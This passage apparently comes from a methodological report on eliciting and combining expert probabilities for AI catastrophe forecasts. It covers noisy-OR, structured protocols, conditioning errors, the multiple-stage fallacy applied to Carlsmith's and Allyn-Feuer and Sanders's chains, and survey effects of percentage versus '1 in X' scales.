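Noisy-OR is a well-known shortcut of this second kind. It applies when several causes can each produce an effect on their own. Suppose that a misaligned AI would cause a major blackout with probability 0.3 if no other cause were present, and that criminals using AI would do so with probability 0.2. If both causes are present, a blackout fails to happen only if both fail to produce one, so its probability is:

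1 − (1 − 0.3) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.44.

The expert gives two numbers, one for each cause, and the formula calculates the probability of a blackout when both causes are present. Another version adds a third number to cover blackouts that happen when neither cause is present. For M causes, this version needs M + 1 numbers instead of 2ᴹ (University of Washington, *NOISY-OR*), so ten causes need 11 numbers instead of 1,024.

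Werner and colleagues describe a test by Zagorecki and Druzdzel, who invented three causes of anti-gravity in an unknown type of rock. Participants switched the causes on and off in a simulation, observed the results, and then estimated the probabilities. Their noisy-OR estimates were more accurate than their direct estimates of the conditional probabilities. But the test's design favoured noisy-OR, because the simulated causes combined in the way the formula assumes. The fit is mixed in real networks. Blomaard and colleagues cite a study in which a generalised version fitted up to half of the tables in two of three existing networks.

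Noisy-OR can combine separate routes to the same outcome, such as a takeover by misaligned AI and a coup by people with obedient AI, provided that neither route makes the other more or less effective. It does not suit the links of Carlsmith's chain, because each premise is necessary and none can produce a catastrophe alone.

Other shortcuts interpolate the table from a few rows that experts have judged. With InterBeta, experts describe only the best and worst cases, and a formula fills in the rest. Blomaard and colleagues used InterBeta to rebuild tables that experts had completed in full, and found that it worked best when each parent had its own weight. *Semi-Automatic Quantification of Bayesian Networks for Software Decision Support* (2026) warns that the number and position of the judged rows affect the workload and how faithful the table is.

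### How structured protocols handle dependence

Structured protocols are fixed procedures for questioning several experts and combining their answers. Their designers developed them mainly to estimate single quantities, such as the cost of an accident, and later added methods for estimating how quantities depend on each other.

In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, experts judge a quantity separately and then discuss it with a facilitator until they agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe. If two quantities depend on each other, the facilitator can ask about one given several different values of the other. The facilitator can also ask how likely it is that both quantities fall on the same side of their medians. An answer of 50% indicates no association, while 70% implies a correlation of about 0.59 if the quantities follow a joint normal distribution, which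 SHELF users have to assume.

Roger Cooke's classical model weights experts' judgments instead of seeking agreement among them. The analyst asks experts calibration questions whose answers the analyst already knows, and gives more weight to experts whose ranges are accurate and narrow. To measure dependence, analysts in this tradition ask experts how likely one quantity is to be above its median if another turns out to be above its own.

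Experts who estimate single quantities well do not necessarily judge dependence well. Werner and colleagues describe a separate score that compares an expert's judgment of how quantities move together with the pattern in real data. In a study of how much rain falls and for how long, the experts with the best scores for single quantities did not have the best scores for dependence. Combining the experts' judgments, weighted by dependence score, gave a better result than relying on any one expert. An organiser of an AI survey could not easily use this method, because there is no data on how often misalignment and disempowerment occur together.

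The IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate," has experts make private estimates, discuss them, and then estimate again. For each item they give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the two limits. Each row of a conditional table is another item to estimate, and the pollinator experts completed their whole table this way. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use IDEA for AI-assisted cyberattacks, dividing an attack into steps and asking experts for the probability that each succeeds. Discussion can reveal that experts read a question differently, but if they all forget the condition, they may agree on a wrong number.

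In practice, researchers are often less careful than these protocols recommend. Werner and colleagues found 53 published case studies in which experts judged dependence, and 37% of them did not explain how the researchers had combined the experts' answers. Partly because suitable experts are scarce, Murray and colleagues are exploring language models as estimators, after checking them against human experts. Some participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* doubted that there was enough evidence for this substitution, although many wanted to test it.

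### Reversing the condition

People often mistakenly give P(A | B) when asked for P(B | A). In the table of 100 worlds, an accident comes first in four of the five worlds where AI systems take control, so the probability of an accident given a takeover is 80%. But the probability of a takeover given an accident is only 10%, because most accidents lead to nothing worse.

Psychologists call this confusion of the inverse, and Werner and colleagues attribute it to judging by resemblance. An accident looks like the start of a takeover story, so people overestimate how often a takeover follows. In AI forecasting, people are especially prone to this mistake when they start with a detailed account of a catastrophe and work backwards. Almost every such account includes a system that deceived its developers, but that does not show how often deceptive systems cause catastrophes. Writing down the counts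 in both directions is an easy way to catch the error.

### Updating too little on the earlier links

Forecasters who don't confuse the probability of A given B with that of B given A may still give the condition too little weight. *Designing a Bayesian Network for Preventive Maintenance from Expert Opinions* (2009) gives the example of asking experts how likely a non-smoker is to get throat cancer. Most give the figure for people in general.

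People also revise their probabilities too little in laboratory experiments. In the 1960s the psychologist Ward Edwards asked people to imagine two bags of poker chips, one with 70% red chips and the other with 30%. Someone picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips from it, of which eight are red. People typically put the chance that it is the mostly red bag at 70% to 80%, but the correct answer is about 97%.

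Updating too little can have a large effect in a chain of claims. Suppose two kinds of world are equally likely. In one, each of four claims has a 90% chance of being true, perhaps because AI is powerful and hard to control. In the other, each has a 10% chance. Within either kind of world, the claims are independent.

Consider a case with two equally likely kinds of world, where each of four links has a 90% chance of being true in the first kind and a 10% chance in the second, independently of the other links. Each link's unconditional probability is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10% = 50%. A careless forecaster multiplies the four 50% probabilities together and gets about 6%. But all four links are true in 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of worlds of the first kind and in almost none of the second, so the true joint probability is about 33%.

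Here are the correct conditional probabilities:

| Link | Probability that this link and all earlier ones are true | Probability of this link given the earlier ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.500 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.410 | 0.410 / 0.500 = 82% |
| 3 | 0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 0.365 | 0.365 / 0.410 = 89% |
| 4 | 0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.1⁴ = 0.328 | 0.328 / 0.365 = 90% |

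The probabilities rise because each true link is evidence about which kind of world this is. If link 1 is true, the chance of being in the first kind of world is 0.45 / 0.50, or 90%. The probability of link 2 is then 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10% = 82%. After two or three true links, the forecaster can be almost sure of being in the first kind of world, and the probability levels off near 90%.

Someone who remembers to update but moves each estimate only halfway from 50% to the correct figure would give 50%, 66%, 69.5% and 70%. These answers look sensible, but their product is 16%, about half the correct value. This kind of error is part of what critics of such chains mean by the "multiple-stage fallacy." If earlier links make later ones less likely, updating too little makes the product too high instead.

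Moskowitz and Sarin argue that people need to judge only unconditional probabilities and probabilities with a single condition, because these leave little room for the more complicated ones to vary. *Designing a Bayesian Network for Preventive Maintenance from Expert Opinions* also advises against asking for probabilities with more than one condition. In the two-worlds example, if we know only that each link has a 50% chance, the probability of all four could be anywhere from 0% to 50%. If we also know that any link has an 82% chance given any other, the range narrows to between 23% and 41%. That would be enough to show that the careless 6% is too low, but not to replace the chain's own conditional probabilities.

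### Learning that a claim is true and making it true

The question "If governments license AI developers, how likely is a catastrophe?" has an evidential and a causal reading. The evidential reading is about how likely a forecaster should think a catastrophe is on learning that governments have introduced licensing. The causal reading is about how likely a catastrophe would be if someone made governments introduce licensing.

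The answers can point in opposite directions. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, that governments are more likely to act if it is hard, and that licensing halves the risk in either case:

| AI is | Chance of licensing | Risk of catastrophe with licensing | Risk without licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to control | 80% | 10% | 20% |
| Easy to control | 20% | 1% | 2% |

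Learning that governments have introduced licensing raises a forecaster's probability that AI is hard to control from 50% to 80%. The risk given licensing is therefore 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 1% = 8.2%. Learning that there is no licensing lowers the probability to 20%, so the risk is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 2% = 5.6%. The forecaster should be more worried after hearing about licensing, even though licensing halves the risk whether or not AI is hard to control.

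Estimating the effect of the policy itself requires holding the chance that AI is hard to control at 50%, because passing a law doesn't change how controllable AI is. The risk is then 5.5% if licensing is imposed in every case and 11% if it is prevented in every case.

The post *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* argues that prices in conditional prediction markets, where traders bet on an outcome if a decision goes a certain way, need not show what the decision would cause. Choosing the policy by lottery would fix the problem, because the choice would then carry no information about the world, but few governments would agree to it. A comment on *Conditional prediction markets are evidential, not causal* points out that letting the market price determine the decision can create another distortion. If officials act only when the price makes a policy look good, traders must also consider what that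 favourable price suggests about the world. A trader who thinks the price is too high may see little point in betting against it, because officials would then drop the policy and the market would cancel the bet.

The chain rule uses the evidential reading, so forecasters should let each earlier link change their view of everything else. But the resulting probabilities can mislead someone who wants to intervene. A forecaster might think catastrophe much less likely if APS systems arrive after 2050 than if they arrive before 2035. Some of that difference may come from having more time to prepare, which a deliberate delay could provide. The rest may arise because a late arrival suggests that the technology is difficult and progress is gradual, and a delay imposed by law would not make either true.

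## Whether splitting a claim into steps lowers the estimate

Dividing a claim into more links should leave its probability unchanged. If an outcome has a 30% chance and its links are equally likely, each link must have a probability of about 82% with six links, 89% with ten, and 95% with 24. But people may not raise their answers enough as the list gets longer. Someone who gives every link 80% gets an overall estimate of 26% with six links, 11% with ten, and 0.5% with 24.

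| Probability of each link | Product of 3 links | Product of 6 links | Product of 10 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 51% | 26% | 11% |
| 90% | 73% | 53% | 35% |
| 95% | 86% | 74% | 60% |
| 99% | 97% | 94% | 90% |

Long chains are also sensitive to small differences between high probabilities. Ten links at 90% multiply to 35% and ten at 95% multiply to 60%, yet few people could explain why they chose 90% for a link rather than 95%.

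### Six stages for Donald Trump

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this problem the multiple-stage fallacy. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, he attributes it to three mistakes. People do not fully imagine that the earlier stages have happened, so they give the later ones too low a probability. They are reluctant to give very high probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make almost anything look unlikely, and a sceptic has a motive to lengthen the list. They also forget that an outcome may happen by other routes that skip some of the stages.

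His main example is a forecast from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to survive. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later wiki version of Yudkowsky's post, lists them as the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, winnowing, delegate accumulation and the endgame. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each stage, and multiplying the six chances gives 1.6%.

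By March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. Prediction markets gave him about a 75% chance of passing the remaining two, while Silver's numbers implied 25%.

Trump won the nomination, but a single surprise does not show that 2% was wrong, and Yudkowsky accepts that a low figure might have been reasonable in advance. The gap between 25% and 75% is better evidence, because it concerns only what Silver should have expected once Trump had come that far. But the gap probably exaggerates the mistake, because traders in March knew which states Trump had won and which rivals were left, while Silver in August could only suppose that Trump had passed four stages.

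Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam (2016), in *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, point to a problem that was visible before anyone voted. Seventeen candidates were running, and all faced similar hurdles. If the same reasoning gave each of them a 2% chance, the total would be 34%, but it should have been close to 100% because one of them was almost certain to win. Equal chances would have meant about 6% each, and Trump was leading the polls. Silver could have answered that some hurdles, such as scrutiny, were higher for Trump than for the others, but he would then have needed to give Trump's rivals much better odds at those stages.

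Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam also note that success at one stage makes success at the others more likely, since the same strengths help throughout and winning brings momentum. If passing the first stage guaranteed passing the rest, six stages at 50% would give Trump a 50% chance. The answer can be anywhere from 2% to 50% depending on how strong this dependence is, so the dependence matters more than any of the six stage probabilities.

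A forecaster had to give the last two stages probabilities of about 90% and 80% to agree with the markets in March. Yudkowsky remarks that these figures would have sounded overconfident without a market price to support them, especially to people who had read about the dangers of overconfidence. But cautious probabilities for the individual stages can imply a confident overall forecast. A forecaster who gives each of the six stages 50% is as uncertain as possible about each one, but ends up 98% confident that Trump will lose.

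Yudkowsky did not think other routes had played a critical role in Silver's forecast. According to the later wiki version, though, Trump gathered enough delegates to avoid a fight at the convention, so he never had to pass the sixth stage.

### Replies from people who use chains

Yudkowsky most harshly criticized a chain of estimates about cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. In that chain, Jeff Kaufman had multiplied about 30 probabilities. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that each probability was conditional on the earlier steps having gone well. For instance, his probability that the cryonics company would go out of business covered only cases in which society had not collapsed. He had also rated it unlikely that running a revived person as a computer simulation would cost too much, because a world in which the earlier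 steps had succeeded would probably have cheap computers.

Kaufman saw simulation as the main route to revival and put the chance of physically reviving a frozen body below 0.1%. He also wanted cryonics to work, and before building the model he had chosen a threshold above which he would sign up.

He conceded that it is hard to imagine having been surprised several times in a row. A comment under Yudkowsky's post illustrates the difficulty. Kaufman's estimates gave a person only about a 3% chance of being frozen properly and staying frozen. If this happened, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry, and that reason would also make most of the later steps more likely. To condition properly, Kaufman would have to look for such explanations at each of 30 steps.

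Surprises should also affect whom a forecaster trusts. If alignment turned out to be difficult, Kokotajlo would have been right about something Thorstad considered nearly impossible, and Thorstad would have reason to take Kokotajlo's other answers more seriously. Yet Thorstad gave disempowerment only a 0.5% chance if the earlier links hold, while Kokotajlo gave it 95%. To be consistent with that 0.5%, Thorstad could give at most a 1-in-190 chance that Kokotajlo's number is right. Thorstad may have had strong separate reasons for the low figure, but it seems to reflect little updating toward Kokotajlo's view.

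Kaufman's argument in favor of chains comes from business. Companies often estimate how many website visitors will buy something by multiplying the rates at which people move from one step to the next, and he reports that this works much better than guessing the final rate directly. The method works so well for companies because they can measure each rate among the visitors who reached that step, so each rate is already conditional on the earlier steps. Forecasters of AI lack such data and have to estimate the conditional probabilities by judgment.

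None of this casts doubt on the chain rule, which is a theorem. Some people online joke about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the belief that the chain rule is false. Commenters also complained that the name "multiple stage fallacy" lets critics dismiss a chain without finding anything wrong with it. In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, for example, one critic of Carlsmith's 5% offered the fallacy as a first guess at why their estimates differed. The guess may be correct, but it doesn't show which of the six numbers Carlsmith should raise.

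Carlsmith had listed Yudkowsky's concerns himself, and he replied that a direct estimate has the opposite weakness, because a person who gives one number for the final outcome may overlook how many things have to happen first. Some outcomes do have many requirements, and a bias in one method does not show that another method is better. He suggested that splitting his argument into more premises might be valuable, because it could reveal requirements hidden within the six premises.

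Carlsmith did not think that other routes made much difference, since he would worry far less about the next half-century if he learned that one of his premises was false. He had added only one or two percentage points for them. Lifland went from 30% to about 35% to 40% when he included every existential catastrophe that AI might cause. In both cases the omitted routes raise the estimate by at most about 40% of its value, which is far too little to explain the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 77%.

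### Whether survival is the longer chain

Soares and Lifland also object that Carlsmith's chain reverses the problem. They think many different failures could each lead to catastrophe, while survival requires a lot to go right. Lifland compares this to a strategy board game, in which players aim for positions that make winning very likely. For humanity, such a position would be one where no company or government is going to deploy an AI system that disempowers people. He worries that readers of a chain about catastrophe instead picture one system, or one group of systems, and ask how likely it is to take over.

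The number of developers can greatly affect the probability of a disaster. Suppose 20 developers each have a 5% chance of releasing a system that causes one. The probability that at least one developer does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, if their chances are independent, but 5% if they all use the same safety methods and succeed or fail together. The real figure depends on how alike the developers are as well as how many there are.

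Carlsmith agreed that a state in which nobody deploys such systems is important and that his report could have stressed it more. But he thought that estimating the chance of a good future would bring in too many other things, including human misuse of well-behaved AI and risks unrelated to AI.

Neither description is logically better than the other. Catastrophe through Carlsmith's chain requires all six links to hold, so people avoid it if any one of them fails. But many things may have to go right for a link to fail. For example, the high-impact failures link is false only if the combined damage from all deployed power-seeking systems stays below roughly a trillion dollars. The link covers every developer, because it refers to "some" deployed systems, but a forecaster who pictures a single laboratory will give it too low a probability. Lifland's objection is therefore a good reason to reread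 that link, though it does not show how much its probability should change.

The multiple-stage objection also applies to a chain of steps needed for survival. Suppose someone argues that two dozen things will change between today's AI systems and ones powerful enough to take over, and that a safety method must cope with all of them on the first attempt. If the method has a 95% chance of coping with each change, multiplying gives a 29% chance of success. But one good method might handle most of the changes at once. A sceptic could have argued in the same way that no program would ever paint attractive pictures, because it would have to master hands, birds, composition and colour. Image generators learned all of these together. However, they did so after many harmless failures, and the argument about powerful AI rests on the premise that there will be none to learn from.

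Arguments built on "or" can instead make the estimate too high. Someone who lists ten independent routes to catastrophe and gives each a 10% chance gets a total of 65%, and even at 5% each the total is 40%. People who are reluctant to say 99% may be equally reluctant to say 0.5%, so a longer list of routes almost automatically produces a higher total. The total will also be too high if the forecaster treats the routes as independent when they tend to occur in the same worlds.

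One check is to break both the outcome and its opposite into steps, then add the two estimates. Ten steps to catastrophe at 80% each give about 11%, and so do ten steps to survival. If every future has to be one or the other, the estimates should total 100%, but they total only about 22%. Giving each of 17 candidates a 2% chance has the same problem, because those chances total only 34%.

### Evidence from experiments

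Psychologists have studied how people judge combinations of events whose true probabilities are known. Maya Bar-Hillel's *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events* (1973) offered people a choice of bets. One bet paid out if they drew a red marble from a bag that was 50% red. Another paid out if they drew a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time. Most people preferred the seven draws, although these gave them a 48% chance of winning (0.9⁷) and the single draw gave them 50%.

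Participants also preferred the single draw to a bet that would have won 52% of the time, on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red. They seem to have stayed too close to the 90% or 10% chance of red on each try. This is evidence for multiplying the probabilities of the steps, since a person who finds each step of an AI argument likely and then guesses the final probability directly may well guess too high.

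Details can make a direct estimate even worse. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a test on 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting conference in 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

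People sometimes judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone, which is impossible. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy. In their best-known test, 142 students read a description that made a woman named Linda sound like a feminist, and 85% of them thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. A detailed story of an AI takeover could similarly lead someone who judges the whole story at once to overestimate its probability.

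Splitting an event into alternatives tends to raise its estimated probability. Tversky and Derek Koehler call this unpacking in *Support Theory* (1994). Students in their study put the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States was from natural causes at 58% on average. When students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the averages added up to 73%. A list of ways that AI could cause a catastrophe should therefore raise the estimate of catastrophe, while a list of ways that people could prevent one should lower it.

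Craig Fox and Robert Clemen studied the reluctance to move away from the middle in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005). Across five studies, people's answers leaned towards giving every listed option the same probability, which means 50% each when the options are true and false. The bias was weaker in people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis also showed it.

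This pull towards 50% lowers a chain product only when the links are likely on the whole. Suppose the correct probabilities are 90%, 90%, 90% and 5%, which multiply to 3.6%, and a forecaster moves each a quarter of the way towards 50%. The answers become 80%, 80%, 80% and about 16%, and the product more than doubles to 8.3%. Good Judgment's superforecasters gave high probabilities for Carlsmith's first links and very low ones for disempowerment, so a pull towards 50% could have made their product too high.

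It would be more useful to know whether splitting a question makes the answer more accurate. In *Divide and Conquer?* (1993), Max Henrion, Gregory Fischer and Theresa Mullin compared people's direct estimates of uncertain quantities with estimates built up from parts. They did not find that building up an estimate made it more accurate or better calibrated. Their subjects were estimating quantities, not the probability of a chain of events, so the result applies only loosely here, but it is evidence against assuming that a longer calculation must be better.

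### Carlsmith's rewordings of his own chain

Carlsmith tried to check his estimate for this kind of bias by rewriting the argument with three premises instead of six. He assigned 65% to APS systems becoming feasible, 35% to alignment being much harder than building attractive but dangerous systems, and 20% to deployed systems disempowering people on a catastrophic scale. The product is 4.6%, compared with 5.1% for the six-premise version.

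The shorter version uses 35% where the longer one uses 40% because the shorter version does not assume strong incentives to build the systems. Without such incentives, Carlsmith expected fewer dangerous systems to look attractive enough to deploy. The two numbers are consistent if alignment difficulty has a 15% chance when incentives are weak, because 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 15% = 35%.

If the extra steps had lowered his estimate, the three-premise version should have given a higher one. It should be at least as high in any case, since every scenario that satisfies all six premises also satisfies the three. Instead, it is half a percentage point lower, though a gap that small means little in numbers this rough.

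He also wrote versions in which each premise concerns something going well. In the shorter one, APS systems do not become feasible (35%), or they do but alignment is not much harder (65%), or it is but the systems do not disempower people on a catastrophic scale (80%). Each probability assumes that the previous escape has failed, so the chance of avoiding the catastrophe is:

0.35 + 0.65 × 0.65 + 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.80 = 0.95.

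These figures are 100% minus the ones in the three-premise version, which guarantees that the two results add up to 100%. The same is true of the positively worded six-premise version and the original. Carlsmith was aiming for consistency, and he doubted that the exercise removed much bias because he had become used to thinking in terms of the six premises. A real test would randomly assign people to the different versions. Soares's 77% came from the three-premise version, but he disagreed with Carlsmith about so much else that his answer is weak evidence of the effect of using fewer premises.

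### A ten-step chain for transformative AGI

The multiple-stage objection has been most prominent in arguments over a chain about when AI will become transformative. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders wrote *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* for a contest that Open Philanthropy held in 2023. By transformative AGI they mean roughly AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They multiply ten conditional probabilities:

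| Step, by 2043 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Developers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI systems can learn faster than humans do | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 per hour for human-level work | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
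| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% | 0.7% |
| Wars do not derail it | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% | 0.4% |

In the online discussion *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, one critic argued that a chain like this ignores how success at one step can make up for failure at another. The critic compared it to adding five uncertain quantities. If each has an even chance of being above average, the chance that all five are is 1 in 32, but their sum still has an even chance of being above average. Similarly, much better algorithms could make up for expensive chips.

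One of the authors replied that they had multiplied conditional probabilities and that their unconditional figures for some steps were far lower. This answers the charge that they treated the steps as independent. It does not fully answer the point about compensation, because a chain of conditional probabilities still leaves out every world in which one step falls short and another makes up for it. The objection is stronger for some steps than for others. An AI that must do nearly all valuable work needs robots almost by definition, but how much computing hardware it needs depends heavily on the algorithms. The critic later acknowledged that the paper does consider algorithms much more efficient than the brain when it estimates running costs.

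The author also defended the 0.4% as a consequence of uncertainty, since the ten estimates range from 16% to 95% and none is extreme. Yudkowsky criticizes this kind of reasoning. Uncertainty about ten steps does not justify near-certainty about the result unless the steps are all necessary and the forecaster has conditioned each one on all the earlier ones.

Other critics looked for particular steps where the conditioning had failed. The paper's 30% chance that war derails progress relies heavily on a conflict over Taiwan, which made much of the world's supply of chips. But the earlier steps assume that chip production has expanded massively, in which case Taiwan might matter much less. One author called this a great criticism and accepted that they might have assumed a distribution of factories too close to the existing one.

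The last five steps also include only events that could knock the world off course for transformative AGI, not events that could put it on course, such as an international race or an economic boom that increases investment in AI. One critic proposed three such events with a 5% chance each. The chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%, and adding it raises the estimate from 0.4% to about 14%. Even at 1% each, the estimate becomes about 3%. An author agreed that they had not assigned probability to these scenarios and that doing so would give much higher numbers. But the critic's figures were only illustrative, and getting a world that is decades behind back on schedule would be much harder than delaying one that is only just on schedule.

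If a forecaster became certain that the necessary algorithms would exist by 2043 and changed nothing else, the product of the chain's ten probabilities would rise only from 0.4% to 0.7%. The arithmetic is correct, because the other nine probabilities already assume that the algorithms exist. But learning that the algorithms had arrived well before 2043 would be much stronger evidence than learning that they would exist by the deadline. The 40% estimate for fast learning partly reflects the possibility that AGI arrives around 2038 and leaves only a few years for training. One author said in the discussion that this step would not be an obstacle if AGI already existed. A forecaster updating the chain should therefore revise the later probabilities according to when the earlier steps came true.

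The 0.4% also dates from June 2023, before several large changes in expert opinion. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, short timelines became popular in late 2024 and early 2025, lost favour in the second half of 2025, and returned in early 2026, while AI systems improved steadily. Prevailing opinion is therefore a poor test of the chain, because the result would depend on when the comparison was made.

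### Products and stated overall estimates

Carlsmith's reviewers and Good Judgment's superforecasters each gave six conditional probabilities and an overall probability, so we can compare each person's overall probability with the product of their six conditional ones. On the reviewers' form, the overall probability was for catastrophe in scenarios where all six premises are true. The product is also an estimate for that event, so other routes to catastrophe cannot explain a difference between the two.

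The two figures usually agree. They match, apart from rounding, for six of the seven reviewers whose answers appear in the table of reviewers' estimates. Of the 21 superforecasters who worked alone in September 2022, 17 gave answers that allow a clear comparison, and 13 of those had an overall figure that matched or nearly matched their product. These are the exceptions:

| Forecaster | Product of the six answers | Stated overall probability |
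|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 44% | 65% |
| Superforecaster, AI expert 4 | 0.007% | 5% |
| Superforecaster, AI expert 9 | 0.4% | 15% |
| Superforecaster, non-expert 1 | 2.8% | 5% |
| Superforecaster, non-expert 6 | 16% | 12% |

The two largest gaps between the direct estimate and the product may come from a misunderstanding of the question. Expert 4 and expert 9 each gave the same figure overall as for the disempowerment link, 5% and 15% respectively, so they may have been giving the chance of disempowerment in a world where the earlier links already hold. If so, the gaps don't show how much the chain lowered the product. Non-expert 10, whose answer was too ambiguous to include, wrote "20% or around 0%" after giving 20% to the catastrophe link, which suggests similar confusion. Kokotajlo is the only one of the five known to have raised his number partly because he distrusted long chains.

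The agreement among the others is weak evidence that chains don't lower estimates. They had just seen Carlsmith's multiplication on the form, so many probably multiplied their own six numbers and wrote down the result. Good Judgment's version also asked about the multiple-stage fallacy, so the superforecasters had seen the objection by the time they finished, and most still submitted the product.

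The superforecasters' final forecasts from May 2023 allow a comparison with a shorter chain. They gave a 40% chance that AGI would exist by 2070, and a 6% chance that, if it did, loss of control over it would destroy humanity or drastically reduce its potential by 2200. Multiplying these two medians gives 2.4%, about 12 times the 0.2% from the medians for Carlsmith's six links. Yudkowsky would predict a higher estimate from the shorter chain, but that chain also allows an extra 130 years for the catastrophe and does not require a trillion dollars of damage first.

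## Percentages, odds and example risks

Carlsmith's three-premise and six-premise chains gave nearly the same answer. The scale people answer on can matter far more than the number of premises. The most extreme known case in this area comes from a public survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 alongside its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) for experts and superforecasters.

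In the survey, 912 college graduates, largely from the UK and the US according to Williams, answered some of the tournament's questions in percentages. The researchers then gave people from the same sample a new form that listed ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents had to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance", a format often loosely called "odds".

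| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", with examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

In a world of eight billion people, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 15 million chance means about 530, so governments would treat the two risks differently.

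*Public Opinion about Existential Risk* reports another survey, of 395 Americans, whose median was also 5% for extinction within 100 years. So percentage questions can give repeatable answers, though those answers may still be inaccurate.

The lower figure is not obviously better. Superforecasters in the XPT gave a median of 0.0043%, or about 1 in 23,000, for extinction by 2100 from natural causes such as asteroids and volcanoes. That is about 650 times the public's second figure for extinction from all causes, though the superforecasters also answered in percentages.

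The median for AI was a similar share of the median for all causes on both forms, 40% on the first and 50% on the second. The medians for different questions may come from different people, so this is only suggestive, but respondents seem to have had some idea of how AI compares with other dangers and very little idea of the absolute level of risk.

### Two changes at once

The second form changed the scale and added examples, so the results cannot show which of the two lowered the answers. Separating them takes four groups, and the survey covered only two of the combinations:

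| | No examples | Examples of rare events |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 5% | not asked |
| "1 in X" | not asked | 1 in 15 million |

The order of the questions was also a problem, because everyone gave the percentage first. A person who then saw the same question again under a list of tiny probabilities might reasonably suspect that the researchers thought the first answer was too high. Assigning people at random to one of the four groups would deal with both problems.

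Readers argued about the cause in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. One blamed the scale, arguing that people mostly see percentages used for things like elections, where they range from about 5% to 95%, and "1 in a million" used for lotteries. The same reader felt that 0.1% sounds low while 1 in 1,000 sounds high, so someone who wants to express "possible, but extremely unlikely" would pick very different numbers on the two scales.

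Another reader suspected that the examples had lowered people's answers, and suggested a test. One group would see rare events written as percentages, such as death by lightning at 0.0003%, and the other would see common events written as "1 in X", such as a die landing on five. If the first group's answers fell sharply and the second group's did not, the examples would be the cause.

### Why the answers may have moved

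The example risks may have acted as anchors, numbers that shift people's estimates towards them only because people have just seen them. The rarest of the three examples above is 1 in 10 million, and both medians are slightly lower. When the Institute removed the lowest examples from the list, several respondents chose the lowest number that remained, according to its research director in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

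This follow-up comes closest to isolating one mechanism, since it changed the examples and kept the scale. However, Karger gives no count beyond "several" and is unsure how to read the result. These respondents may have a poor sense of the numbers, or they may be using the bottom of the list to say that the risk is very low. If the latter, they are ranking the risk against the examples, and a different list would produce a different probability without anyone having changed their mind.

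Percentages might also have a floor of 1%, because people who think in whole numbers may reject 0% as meaning "impossible". The public's answers on nuclear extinction fit this idea, since the median was 1% for both 2030 and 2050, although the second period is more than three times as long. But the floor can't explain the whole effect. A median of 5% means that at least half the respondents said 5% or more, when they could have said 1%, 2%, 3% or 4%. And the public's median for AI extinction by 2030 was 0.001%, so many respondents were willing to go below 1% when a risk seemed remote enough.

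Some people may write 50% to mean "I don't know". Such answers would raise an average a great deal and a median much less. Suppose a fifth of respondents did this and everyone else gave a sincere answer below 50%. The overall median would then be the 62.5th percentile of the sincere answers instead of their median. The size of that shift depends on how spread out the sincere answers are, and it could hardly produce a 750,000-fold difference by itself unless they ranged over many orders of magnitude. Asking for answers as "1 in X" would discourage this use of 50%, because that scale has no visible midpoint.

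The remaining possible explanation is that people have little feel for small probabilities. Karger recalls that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, told an interviewer she was optimistic about the risk of AI causing human extinction and put the chance at about 15%.

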